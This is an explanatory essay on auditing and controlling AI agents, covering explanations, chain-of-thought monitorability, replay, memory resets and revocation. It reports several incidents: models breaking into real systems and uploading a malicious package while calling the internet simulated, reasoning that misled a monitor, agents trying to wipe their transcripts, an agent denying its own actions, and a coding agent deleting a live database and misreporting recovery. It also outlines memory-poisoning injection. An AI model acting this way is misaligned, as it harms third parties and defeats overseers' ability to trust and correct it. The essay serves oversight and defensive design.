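Explanations of a decision the model has just made are more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. A second model then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first would decide about a slightly different patient. Across 18 models, the explanations reduced the second model's errors by 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings.

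But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because one mostly tested forecasts and the other tested explanations of simple decisions the model had already made. "Why did you pay this invoice?" is therefore a better question than "What would you do if a supplier billed twice?" But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't settle whether models have special access to their own inner states, and a 2026 review, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the evidence on that mixed. An agent's account can also be false. OpenAI reported in October 2026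 that one of its agents had denied something it had done.

### Chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts and without anyone asking for it, so the text is less likely to be an excuse made up afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed the attack quite openly in theirs. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out what has to be true before anyone can rely on this text:

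1. The model has to write out its reasoning in order to do hard tasks.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text matches the computation that produces the action.
4. A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the actions alone.

Evidence for one of these conditions doesn't establish the others, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) indicates. Researchers have known for some time that the third condition often fails. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts experiments in which they planted hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Developers can accidentally make this problem worse if they penalise a model in training for writing about cheating, because it may learn to keep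 cheating without mentioning it.

The first condition has recently begun to weaken. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models (quoted in Davies and Bearman). Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, although the text remained legible. OpenAI adds that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, mostly in trials where researchers instructed them to. But it also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that upgrades its payments agent may therefore get one that breaks fewer rules but whose reasons are harder to check.

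A company that uses an AI agent may not get to read the agent's reasons. Developers have a commercial motive to keep the raw chain of thought private, because rivals could use it to train their own models.

### Measuring activations

In principle, activations are the best evidence of an agent's reasons, since they are part of the process that produces the action, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

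*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes an approach that avoids that problem. The researchers trained models on a task that gave them preferences without stating them. After enough training, the models began to report these preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to. The researchers then traced which internal activity affected a model's decisions and which affected its descriptions of its preferences. The overlap was significantly larger in models whose reports were accurate. A developer could perhaps use this kind of measurement to judge whether an agent's explanation draws on whatever drove its action, without having to decode the internal activity behind either. So far the evidence comes from a controlled setting, which is very different from practical work such as paying bills.

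Other tools try to translate activations into English. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders, which produce a paragraph describing what a set of activations represents. They can also confabulate, plausibly describing something that isn't there. A company that rents its agent normally can't use such tools, although one that runs a model with published weights can.

### Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet

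Anthropic had to use all these methods on its own models after several broke into real systems. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four such incidents, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a Claude model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

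The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a piece of Python software, and that nobody had registered the software's name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. PyPI required an email address, so it took hundreds of actions trying email providers and looking for a phone number, and at one point for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. The machines probably all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that firm's live database.

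The model described the internet as a simulation throughout its chain of thought. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it largely accepted such statements, on which the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

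Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of a set of experiments. It showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run to ask whether the model's actions might affect anyone outside the exercise. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when it was assured that the operators wouldn't read the reply. When Anthropic then asked why it was carrying on despite the possible harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

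Then Anthropic edited the evidence just before the model committed to its plan and let it continue. With clearer signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that much extra doubt should have made attacks less frequent. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

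In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, its translated activations included a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic concluded that the model had behaved recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, but found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

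A different result should worry a principal who relies on automated monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the chain of thought included and about 50% with it removed. The model's argument that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. Davies and Bearman's fifth condition had failed so badly that the monitor did better without the reasoning text.

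Claude Opus 4.7 gave a more reliable account of its reasons in another incident. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and wrote in its chain of thought that the company's website was real. Asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, it admitted every time that nobody had. Its stated reason did predict its behaviour. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often it continued the attack, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic learned that Opus 4.7's stated reason was a better guide than Mythos 5's by changing the facts and running the models again, and nobody could have known this from the transcripts alone.

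### Why good conduct in a test may not carry over

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Any test leaves something out, so the payments company could try its agent on a thousand sample invoices, including duplicates, and not think to test what it does when the purchase-order system is down and forty suppliers are waiting.

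Models can also recognise tests. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic without new breakthroughs, cites 2025 research in which models detected that they were being tested and behaved well to pass. People do this too, for example when a restaurant kitchen is inspected. A clean result may therefore show only how the agent behaves when it detects a test.

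Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, taking real systems for a test and behaving worse as a result. Anthropic suggests that training may have encouraged this, since many training tasks take place on imitation websites where actions have no consequences. In one such task, Mythos 5 had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without permission might be financial misuse, then used it anyway, reasoning that this was only a sandbox.

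Repeating the test with newer models provides only limited evidence. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the results don't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

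A perfect score needs similar caution. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Mythos 5 also had a perfect score of zero on Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, even though it had uploaded malicious software to PyPI.

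### The white-box dispute

Anthropic could inspect every weight in Mythos 5, which makes the incident a useful test of an argument that began in 2023, when Belrose and Pope called AIs "white boxes" because developers have this kind of access. Their main example of what the access allows was gradient descent, the standard training method. For each weight, an algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease would improve the model's score. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats this many times. If a model were secretly plotting against its developer, they argued, training would tend to dismantle the plot, because the circuits involved could be doing something that raised the score instead.

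In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes proposed that everyone stop using the term. He hoped both sides could accept that developers have this access, but also that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, aircraft designers who learned that their plane pitched left in low air pressure would probably find out why quite soon.

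Byrnes also objected to the claim about secret plots, arguing that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, however much they think and learn in the meantime. Learning might likewise fail to remove hidden motives in a future AI that learned more like a brain does. Belrose wasn't persuaded, and asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to remove every secret desire.

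The best reply from Belrose's side is that the white-box argument never depended on understanding the model. Gradient descent changes the weights directly and works whether or not anybody knows what they do. Belrose thought it had a much better record of making models behave well than attempts to decode them. The best objection is that gradient descent only improves the score somebody chose, in the situations somebody thought to include. A bad tendency that doesn't lower the score in those situations can survive training, and a developer who can't interpret the weights won't see it.

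The evidence from Mythos 5 partly supports both sides. Anthropic had all the weights and training data, but it missed the problem before release and still hasn't found a single root cause, as Byrnes would expect. Yet when Anthropic took a half-trained version of the model and added more exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure, its biased reasoning became milder. It averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The training helped although nobody knew exactly what had caused the bias, much as Belrose and Pope would expect. Before release, Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few such exercises. It released the version without them, largely because its staff found that one more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

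The dispute matters less than it seems for a manager who wants to know why her agent paid supplier 114, because white-box access doesn't yet give anyone a dependable account of an agent's reasons. Belrose herself doubted that any complete description of a language model could be intuitive to a human. White-box access does help a developer change what an agent does, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this can work well once someone knows what to correct.

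### Employees' motives are hidden too

An agent leaves far more evidence of its reasons than the clerk does. She can lie about why she paid an invoice, or sincerely give the wrong explanation. Her employer can't read her thoughts before she acts, even in the patchy form that an agent's chain of thought provides. Her employer also can't rerun her decision with one fact changed, as it could with an agent.

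But an employer needs less evidence about a person than about an AI agent, because she has the same kind of mind as the person. She knows from her own experience how boredom, resentment and the fear of looking stupid affect someone's work. She can guess that a clerk who has just lost a promotion may become careless, and that one who is deep in debt may be tempted to steal. She can also learn from other people's experience. Auditors, for example, are wary of a bookkeeper who never takes a holiday, because a stand-in might discover something the bookkeeper is hiding. Plenty of trusted clerks have still turned out to be thieves, but ten years of honest work are decent evidence about the eleventh, partly because clerks hardly ever come to believe that their office is a simulation.

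Blandfort and Pawar's results give some idea of how far a similar record could help with agents. Their best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with what the model did, against 0.04 for the model's own forecasts. An employer does roughly the same thing when she relies on knowing how people behave. But the average failed on one of the evaluations most like office work, in which agents had to follow a policy while carrying out tasks. The correlation there was −0.09, and about 97% of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to the individual model. A company that wants to know how its payments agent tends to behave therefore needs a record of that particular model, and a new record when the vendor replaces it.

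## Replaying a run and resetting memory

A company can build a record of its agent's behavior much faster than an employer gets to know a clerk, because it can rerun the agent on last Tuesday's invoice as often as it likes. The agent need not remember the earlier attempts. If something has gone wrong, the company can wipe the agent's memory. How much replays and resets help depends on the kind of replay and on what the reset clears.

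### Three things called replay

The agent paid the $4,200 invoice from supplier 114 without searching for an earlier one. The company could play back that run, rerun it, or rerun it with changes.

Playback means stepping through the stored record without running the agent. It is safe and takes little compute, but the manager can't learn anything from it that isn't already in the log.

A rerun starts the agent again from the same point with the same inputs, which helps distinguish a habit from a fluke. Suppose an agent skipped a search on Tuesday. If it skips the search in 19 of 20 reruns, the company should expect it to do so next week too, but if it skips the search in only one, Tuesday's omission was a fluke.

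An altered rerun changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The company might move the note about supplier 114 to the end of the working context, where it may have more influence, and see whether the agent now searches. Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 with edited evidence were altered reruns.

After an agent makes a mistake, the manager mostly wants to know whether it would have done the same thing anyway. Only comparing altered reruns with ordinary ones can answer that. An employer can't rerun a clerk's decision to find out whether the clerk paid only because the supplier's email was so insistent. At best, she could send insistent emails to some clerks and polite ones to others, but she would learn about clerks in general and very little about the one who paid.

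### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Reruns would be easy to interpret if an agent always did the same thing with the same inputs. Often it doesn't.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example of an agent handling a refund request. The agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of refusing. Two runs that differ at this point can end with different decisions about the refund. The company can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. It can also fix the seed, the number a computer uses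 to generate its random draws, so that each rerun uses the same draws.

Rounding causes variation even at temperature zero. In ordinary double precision, a computer keeps about 16 significant digits, and the numbers it can store near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart. The order of addition therefore matters:

*(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1*

*10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0*

In the second line, the computer can't store −10²⁰ + 1 exactly, so it rounds the result to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. Language models typically use far less precise numbers, and they do an enormous number of additions for every token. Adding in a different order usually changes the probabilities only very slightly, which has no effect unless two tokens are almost tied. If they are, the model may write a different word, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources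 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips could significantly change a model's responses. Models that write long chains of thought were affected most, because early differences had more text in which to grow.

The model may also have changed. Vendors update and retire their models, and a rerun on this month's version doesn't show what last month's would have done.

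The company's other records also change after the original run. By the time anyone reruns the $4,200 invoice, the payment system lists it as paid and the purchase order as closed, so the agent is given a different case. If the real payment tool is still connected, the rerun might pay the supplier again. To rerun the case safely and accurately, the company has to give the agent saved copies of what each tool originally returned and replace the payment tool with a simulated one. It also needs a copy of the stored memory as it was on Tuesday, the list of tools and the exact text of the working context. If it logs only the agent's actions, it can review the run but not repeat it.

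Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much agents vary in practice. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the temperature at zero wherever the vendor allowed it. Some of the tasks came from a simulated airline's customer service desk, where agents issued refunds and changed bookings. The researchers scored each task by

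*consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeeded − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, including recent ones, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order could matter a great deal to the payments company, since searching for an earlier invoice is much less useful after the company has paid.

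The company learns little from a single rerun because the agent's work varies between runs. A clerk's work also varies from day to day, so inconsistency alone isn't a reason to prefer the clerk.

### Making a run repeatable

The best-known work on the rounding problem is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines. The paper points out that a chip can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same answer each time. Many engineers had assumed instead that the thousands of calculations running side by side on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, so that the chip adds up their results in an unpredictable order too.

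They blamed batching instead. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The answer one customer gets can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

The researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The researchers fixed this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also slowed the computation. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

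The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported two separate training runs with identical results. But the speed penalty remained a problem. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a server process 11 requests at once. When they required repeatable output for just one, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. They suggested that this slowdown might be why people mostly used repeatable output for debugging and verification.

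The performance penalty has since shrunk. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of fixing the order of every sum, and handled 15% to 324% more work than the original approach. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. The built-in repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes, whereas Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

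A company that runs an open model on its own servers may soon be able to make the model's part of every run repeatable, with the model running only a few per cent slower. A company that rents its agent can do this only if the vendor offers it. Even if the model's calculations are exactly repeatable, a replayed run can differ because the outside world has changed. Repeatability also doesn't make the agent more predictable on new work. An agent that makes the same mistake every time on one invoice may handle another correctly because the date is different.

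### Finding the cause of a mistake

Suppose the company moves the note about supplier 114 to the end of the working context and reruns the agent 20 times, and the agent searches for an earlier invoice in 17 of those runs. To tell whether the note's position explains the mistake, the company also needs to rerun the agent 20 times with the note where it was. If the agent searches in four of those runs, moving the note raised the rate from 20% to 85%, and the company has found something worth fixing. If it searches in 16 of them, the note's position hardly matters and Tuesday's payment was due to chance.

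*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a test around this comparison in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, dealt with product recalls and wrote off damaged stock. When an agent failed a task, another model read the whole run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

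The researchers began with 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had also failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. In 16 of them, the agent succeeded in at least two of five placebo replays, in which nothing was changed. Without the placebo, the researchers could have credited a model with repairing runs that would have succeeded on replay anyway.

On the 62 failures that remained, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though there were five that no model could repair. That is a good result for an automated investigator, and far more than anyone can do with a clerk's mistake. But a model that repairs failures well may not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five models at stepping in during a run. An effective repair also need not identify the original cause. A phone call to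 the warehouse might have stopped the $4,200 payment, but the lack of a call wasn't why the agent paid.

An altered rerun is reliable only if its starting point is restored accurately, and it is easy to restore one badly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 moments in a simulated task where tools sometimes failed at random. For simplicity, they used a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each snapshot five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

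The snapshots had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same in all cases, so anyone who checked only the outcome would have missed the difference. A company that reruns its agent five times and gets the same result each time might therefore still be studying a slightly different run from the one that went wrong. To rule this out, it has to compare the reruns with the original log.

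A faithful restoration also makes it harder for the agent to recognise a test, which matters because agents sometimes behave differently when they do. A rerun from an exact copy of a real working day gives the agent no more clues than the day itself did, although an imitation payment tool that returns odd messages could reveal the test.

Rerunning an agent requires access to its model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so Wijk and colleagues could read what its agents wrote but couldn't rerun them. A company that rents its agent faces a milder version of this problem when the vendor retires a model, so it should finish any reruns with altered conditions before then.

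### What 3,000 clean runs prove

The company can also learn from repetition without making any run exactly repeatable. Suppose it tests the agent on 3,000 invoices, chosen at random from the kind that it normally receives, and finds no breach of its rules. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%*

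The company can therefore be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rules on fewer than about one invoice in 1,000. One instance of the agent, processing 600 invoices an hour, can provide this evidence in five hours. A human clerk processing ten an hour would need seven and a half working weeks, and her boss would rarely have someone check all her work.

But a breach rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 breaches in a million payments. The same instance would process a million payments in about ten weeks of continuous work, while a human clerk would need about fifty years. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would have to run about three million test invoices without a breach.

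The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones and that each is a separate trial. The company would learn only about one invoice by running it 3,000 times. If it has made the agent fully repeatable, it would get the same result every time, so some variety is useful here.

Fraud is a bigger problem for this kind of evidence, because an average over ordinary invoices doesn't limit how badly the agent can do on one designed to deceive it. If one wording in 100,000 fools the agent, random testing will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it will use it every time.

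### What a reset clears

A reset clears less than it seems to, because much of what an agent has done lies outside its working context and stored memory.

| Part | After a reset | The payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Gone | Forgets the invoice, the purchase order and any instructions hidden in them |
| Stored memory | Gone, or back to an earlier copy | Forgets that supplier 114 bills twice |
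| Model weights | Unchanged | Has the same habits and weaknesses as before |
| Files and records | Still there | A supplier's bank details stay as the agent last entered them |
| Messages | Still there | Suppliers keep the emails it sent |
| Effects on others | Still there | The money has gone, and a colleague may have acted on a wrong figure |

A gap between what the agent remembers and what it has done can itself be dangerous. Suppose the company resets the agent just after it sends a payment but before the invoice is marked as paid. The agent then finds the invoice still marked unpaid, doesn't remember paying it, and pays it again. The company can prevent this with an access limit that doesn't depend on the agent's memory, by having the payment system reject a second payment for the same invoice number.

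The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had files outside their memory. Their environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its posts on the message board untouched. Agents could also pass knowledge to each other through the board. About ten hours in, the agent that had founded the board gave a file of its research on cheating to a newly arrived agent with the same task. Clearing either agent's memory would have achieved little while that file remained.

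A reset can destroy evidence too. Wijk and colleagues found that some of these agents tried to trigger a reset because it would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any of them had succeeded by 13 July, although a successful attempt would have been hard to see for the same reason. Before resetting anything, a company should therefore copy the log and the memory to somewhere the agent can't reach, or it may fix the problem without learning what caused it.

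### Discarding a bad state

Resets are still worth having, because what an agent has recently read can greatly change its behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recount an experiment from *The Memory Curse* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, in which models repeatedly played games that reward selfishness in the short run and cooperation in the long run. One model cooperated only 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced most of its record of earlier rounds with invented, cooperative ones, without changing its weights, it cooperated 97.4% of the time. Weaker models changed less, but it seems that much of what looks like an agent's character can come from its context, and a reset removes that part in a second.

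Agents also seem to be bad at correcting their own mistakes. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Chen and colleagues gave models the same false statement but varied where it appeared to come from. Models openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared to be their own earlier thought. This suggests that a company with a confused agent may do better to give the work to a fresh instance than to argue with the old one.

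The simplest way to use memory resets is to have the agent start each invoice with an empty context. If a fraudster hides instructions in one invoice, they may affect the payment of that invoice, but they are gone before the agent reads the next. An employer can't make a clerk forget one supplier's appeal for sympathy before she opens the next supplier's invoice.

Stored memory weakens this protection. For example, a fake invoice might lead the agent to save a note that head office has approved supplier 231 and no further checks are necessary. Each later instance may load that note and treat it as the company's own knowledge, even after the invoice has left the context. A prompt injection that reaches stored memory may therefore only have to work once to affect later runs, while an ordinary one has to work each time. Security researchers have shown since 2024 that hidden text in documents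 and web pages can plant lasting false notes in an assistant's memory.

The company can keep dated copies of the memory and restore one from before the attack, but only if it knows when the attack happened. If it discovers in June that someone planted the note in March, restoring February's copy also deletes several months of useful notes. It could delete only the false note, but by then the agent may have written others that rely on it, such as a reminder to pay supplier 231 first. A log of which notes the agent had loaded when it wrote each new one would make these easier to find. It would be safer still to let the agent only propose notes and have a person or a separate program approve them, at least where a note would relax a check.

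Errors in files can be just as persistent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite *ChainSWE* (2026), in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they were given a correct version of the software before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on what earlier work had left behind. At the payments company, a list of suppliers might contain several wrong account numbers, and an agent would trust that list as much after a reset as before.

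### Forgetting the correction

A reset discards good lessons along with bad ones. Suppose the manager notices on Monday that the agent has split an invoice to get under the ceiling, and tells it never to do so again. If her instruction exists only in the working context, and that is reset overnight, the agent won't have it on Tuesday. A human clerk usually needs to be told only once, partly because a second correction would be embarrassing.

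The manager can put the correction in the agent's standing instructions, which the software loads at the start of every run. In one respect this works better than telling a person, because every instance gets the new rule at once, in the same words. But someone has to write the rule down, and it has to cover future cases as well as the one that prompted it. A clerk who is told not to split an invoice will probably understand that she shouldn't ask the supplier to split it for her either. An agent might not, and the company can only find out by testing it. After a year of corrections, the instructions may also run to many pages, and a rule in the middle may have no more effect than the note about supplier 114 had.

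Resetting an agent's memory doesn't change its weights, so the agent keeps the disposition that caused the trouble. A clerk who has fallen for a forged letter from head office is harder to fool with the next one, and she will probably warn her colleagues. If the company resets the agent and changes nothing else, a fraudulent invoice that fooled it on Monday will probably fool it again on Tuesday, and the fraudster, who remembers that it worked, has good reason to resend it.

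## Instant revocation and the speed of harm

If the fraudster resends that invoice and the agent starts to pay it, the company can revoke the agent, which means withdrawing its credentials or stopping its process. Either can take about a second. But somebody first has to notice the problem and decide to act, and somebody has to repair the damage afterwards.

| Step | The human clerk | The agent |
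|---|---|---|
| Notice | The manager reconciles the accounts, or a colleague speaks up | An alert goes off, or a supplier complains |
| Decide | The manager hears her side and perhaps calls a lawyer | Whoever is on call judges whether the alert is real |
| Withdraw credentials | IT disables her login in seconds | The same, if the agent has credentials of its own |
| Stop the process | Someone walks her to the door | Someone ends the program, in seconds |
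| Undo the effects | The company asks the bank to recall payments and corrects its records | The same |

Withdrawing an agent's credentials and stopping its process are the only steps that can be instant, and a company usually needs to do both. An agent that loses its credentials but keeps running may find others, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. If the company stops the process but leaves the credentials valid, anyone who has copied them can still use them.

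### Dismissing a clerk

People who praise revocation usually contrast it with the slow process of dismissing an employee. In Britain, an employee with ten years' service must normally get at least ten weeks' notice and can go to a tribunal if she thinks the dismissal is unfair. But most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without notice, although not for discriminatory reasons.

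But these rules protect the clerk's job and pay, not her login. An employer who suspects her of fraud can suspend her on full pay and disable her account the same morning, about as fast as they could cut off the agent's access.

A company can pause an agent on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend an employee, which matters more than how quickly it can shut the agent off. Suspending an innocent clerk humiliates her and alarms her colleagues, so a decent manager wants good evidence first. The company can pause an agent on a hunch and restart it an hour later without an apology.

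The clerk also keeps her knowledge of the company after she leaves. She knows which suppliers nobody checks and what size of payment gets a second look, and she may remember a colleague's password. Her contract can forbid her to use confidential information, but her employer can't make her forget it. Resetting an agent erases what it knows about the company, except for anything it has already sent elsewhere.

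### Five minutes against six weeks

How much a worker can do before the company stops it depends on three numbers:

*actions before the stop = instances × actions per hour × hours until stopped*

Suppose a clerk makes 10 payments an hour and her manager catches her after 250 hours, a little over six working weeks. Then suppose 500 agents make 60 payments an hour each, and the company stops them after five minutes, or a twelfth of an hour:

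*one clerk: 1 × 10 × 250 = 2,500 payments*

*500 agents: 500 × 60 × 1/12 = 2,500 payments*

The company stopped the agents 3,000 times sooner, but together they also made payments 3,000 times faster. If every payment was fraudulent and at the $5,000 ceiling, the company lost $12.5 million in both cases.

A short delay in stopping the agents does more harm than the same delay in stopping the clerk, who makes only ten payments an hour while the agents make 500 a minute. If an alert at two in the morning wakes an engineer who needs twenty minutes to get to a laptop, the agents make another 10,000 payments in that time.

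The number of payments prevented also depends on which part of the five minutes the company shortens. Suppose the alert takes three minutes to go off, the engineer takes 110 seconds to decide, and withdrawing the credentials takes the last ten seconds. Making the withdrawal instant would prevent about 83 payments, while halving the time before the alert would prevent 750. A company choosing between two products should therefore pay more attention to how quickly each one detects trouble than to how quickly it stops an agent.

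These figures assume that every payment is bad. If only one in a hundred is bad, 2,500 payments include 25 bad ones, but a problem that rare is harder to notice, so the agents will probably run for longer.

### When a cap or a delay does more

A company can also limit the damage without relying on anyone to notice it, for example by having the payment system cap total payments at $50,000 a day. If every payment were at the $5,000 ceiling, 500 agents would reach that cap after ten payments, which would take them 1.2 seconds, less time than any engineer would need to stop them.

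The payment system has to apply the cap to the total across all the agents, because a separate cap of $50,000 for each of the 500 would allow $25 million a day. A company whose legitimate payments exceed $50,000 a day could apply the cap only to suppliers whose bank details have changed in the past month, since fake invoices usually direct payment to a new account.

A hold on each payment works differently. If the company can cancel payments during the hold, the number that actually go out is

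*instances × actions per hour × (hours until stopped − hours of hold)*

or zero if the hold is longer. With a hold of 24 hours and a stop after five minutes, no money leaves. If nobody notices for 30 hours, six hours' worth of payments go out, which for these agents is 180,000. A hold therefore works very well up to its own length and much less well after that. A cap keeps working even if nobody ever looks, although the company can go on losing $50,000 every day.

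Permissions that expire automatically are another way to arrange a stop in advance. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends giving an agent access only for its current task, so an agent that needed the billing database at two o'clock no longer has access at three. It also recommends absolute bans, such as never writing to the financial ledger, that hold whatever other permissions the agent gains. Its author's company, Redpanda, sells infrastructure for agents, but the advice is sound. If the payments agents' credentials expire every ten minutes unless an automatic check renews them, a fault that the check detects can affect at most 5,000 payments, even if everyone is asleep.

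When harm happens faster than people can notice it, a cap or a hold limits the damage more than the ability to stop an agent quickly. This will usually be the case with hundreds of agents, but if a single agent makes one payment a minute, a person who reacts promptly can still prevent much of the harm.

### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database, including records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By his own public account, Lemkin found out only afterwards, too late to stop the deletion.

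The agent then told him that he couldn't get the data back. He tried to restore the database anyway and succeeded, but he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Undoing the effects is often the hardest step of revocation, but here it was the step that saved him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases its agents use for development from the live ones, an access limit that works however quickly a customer reacts.

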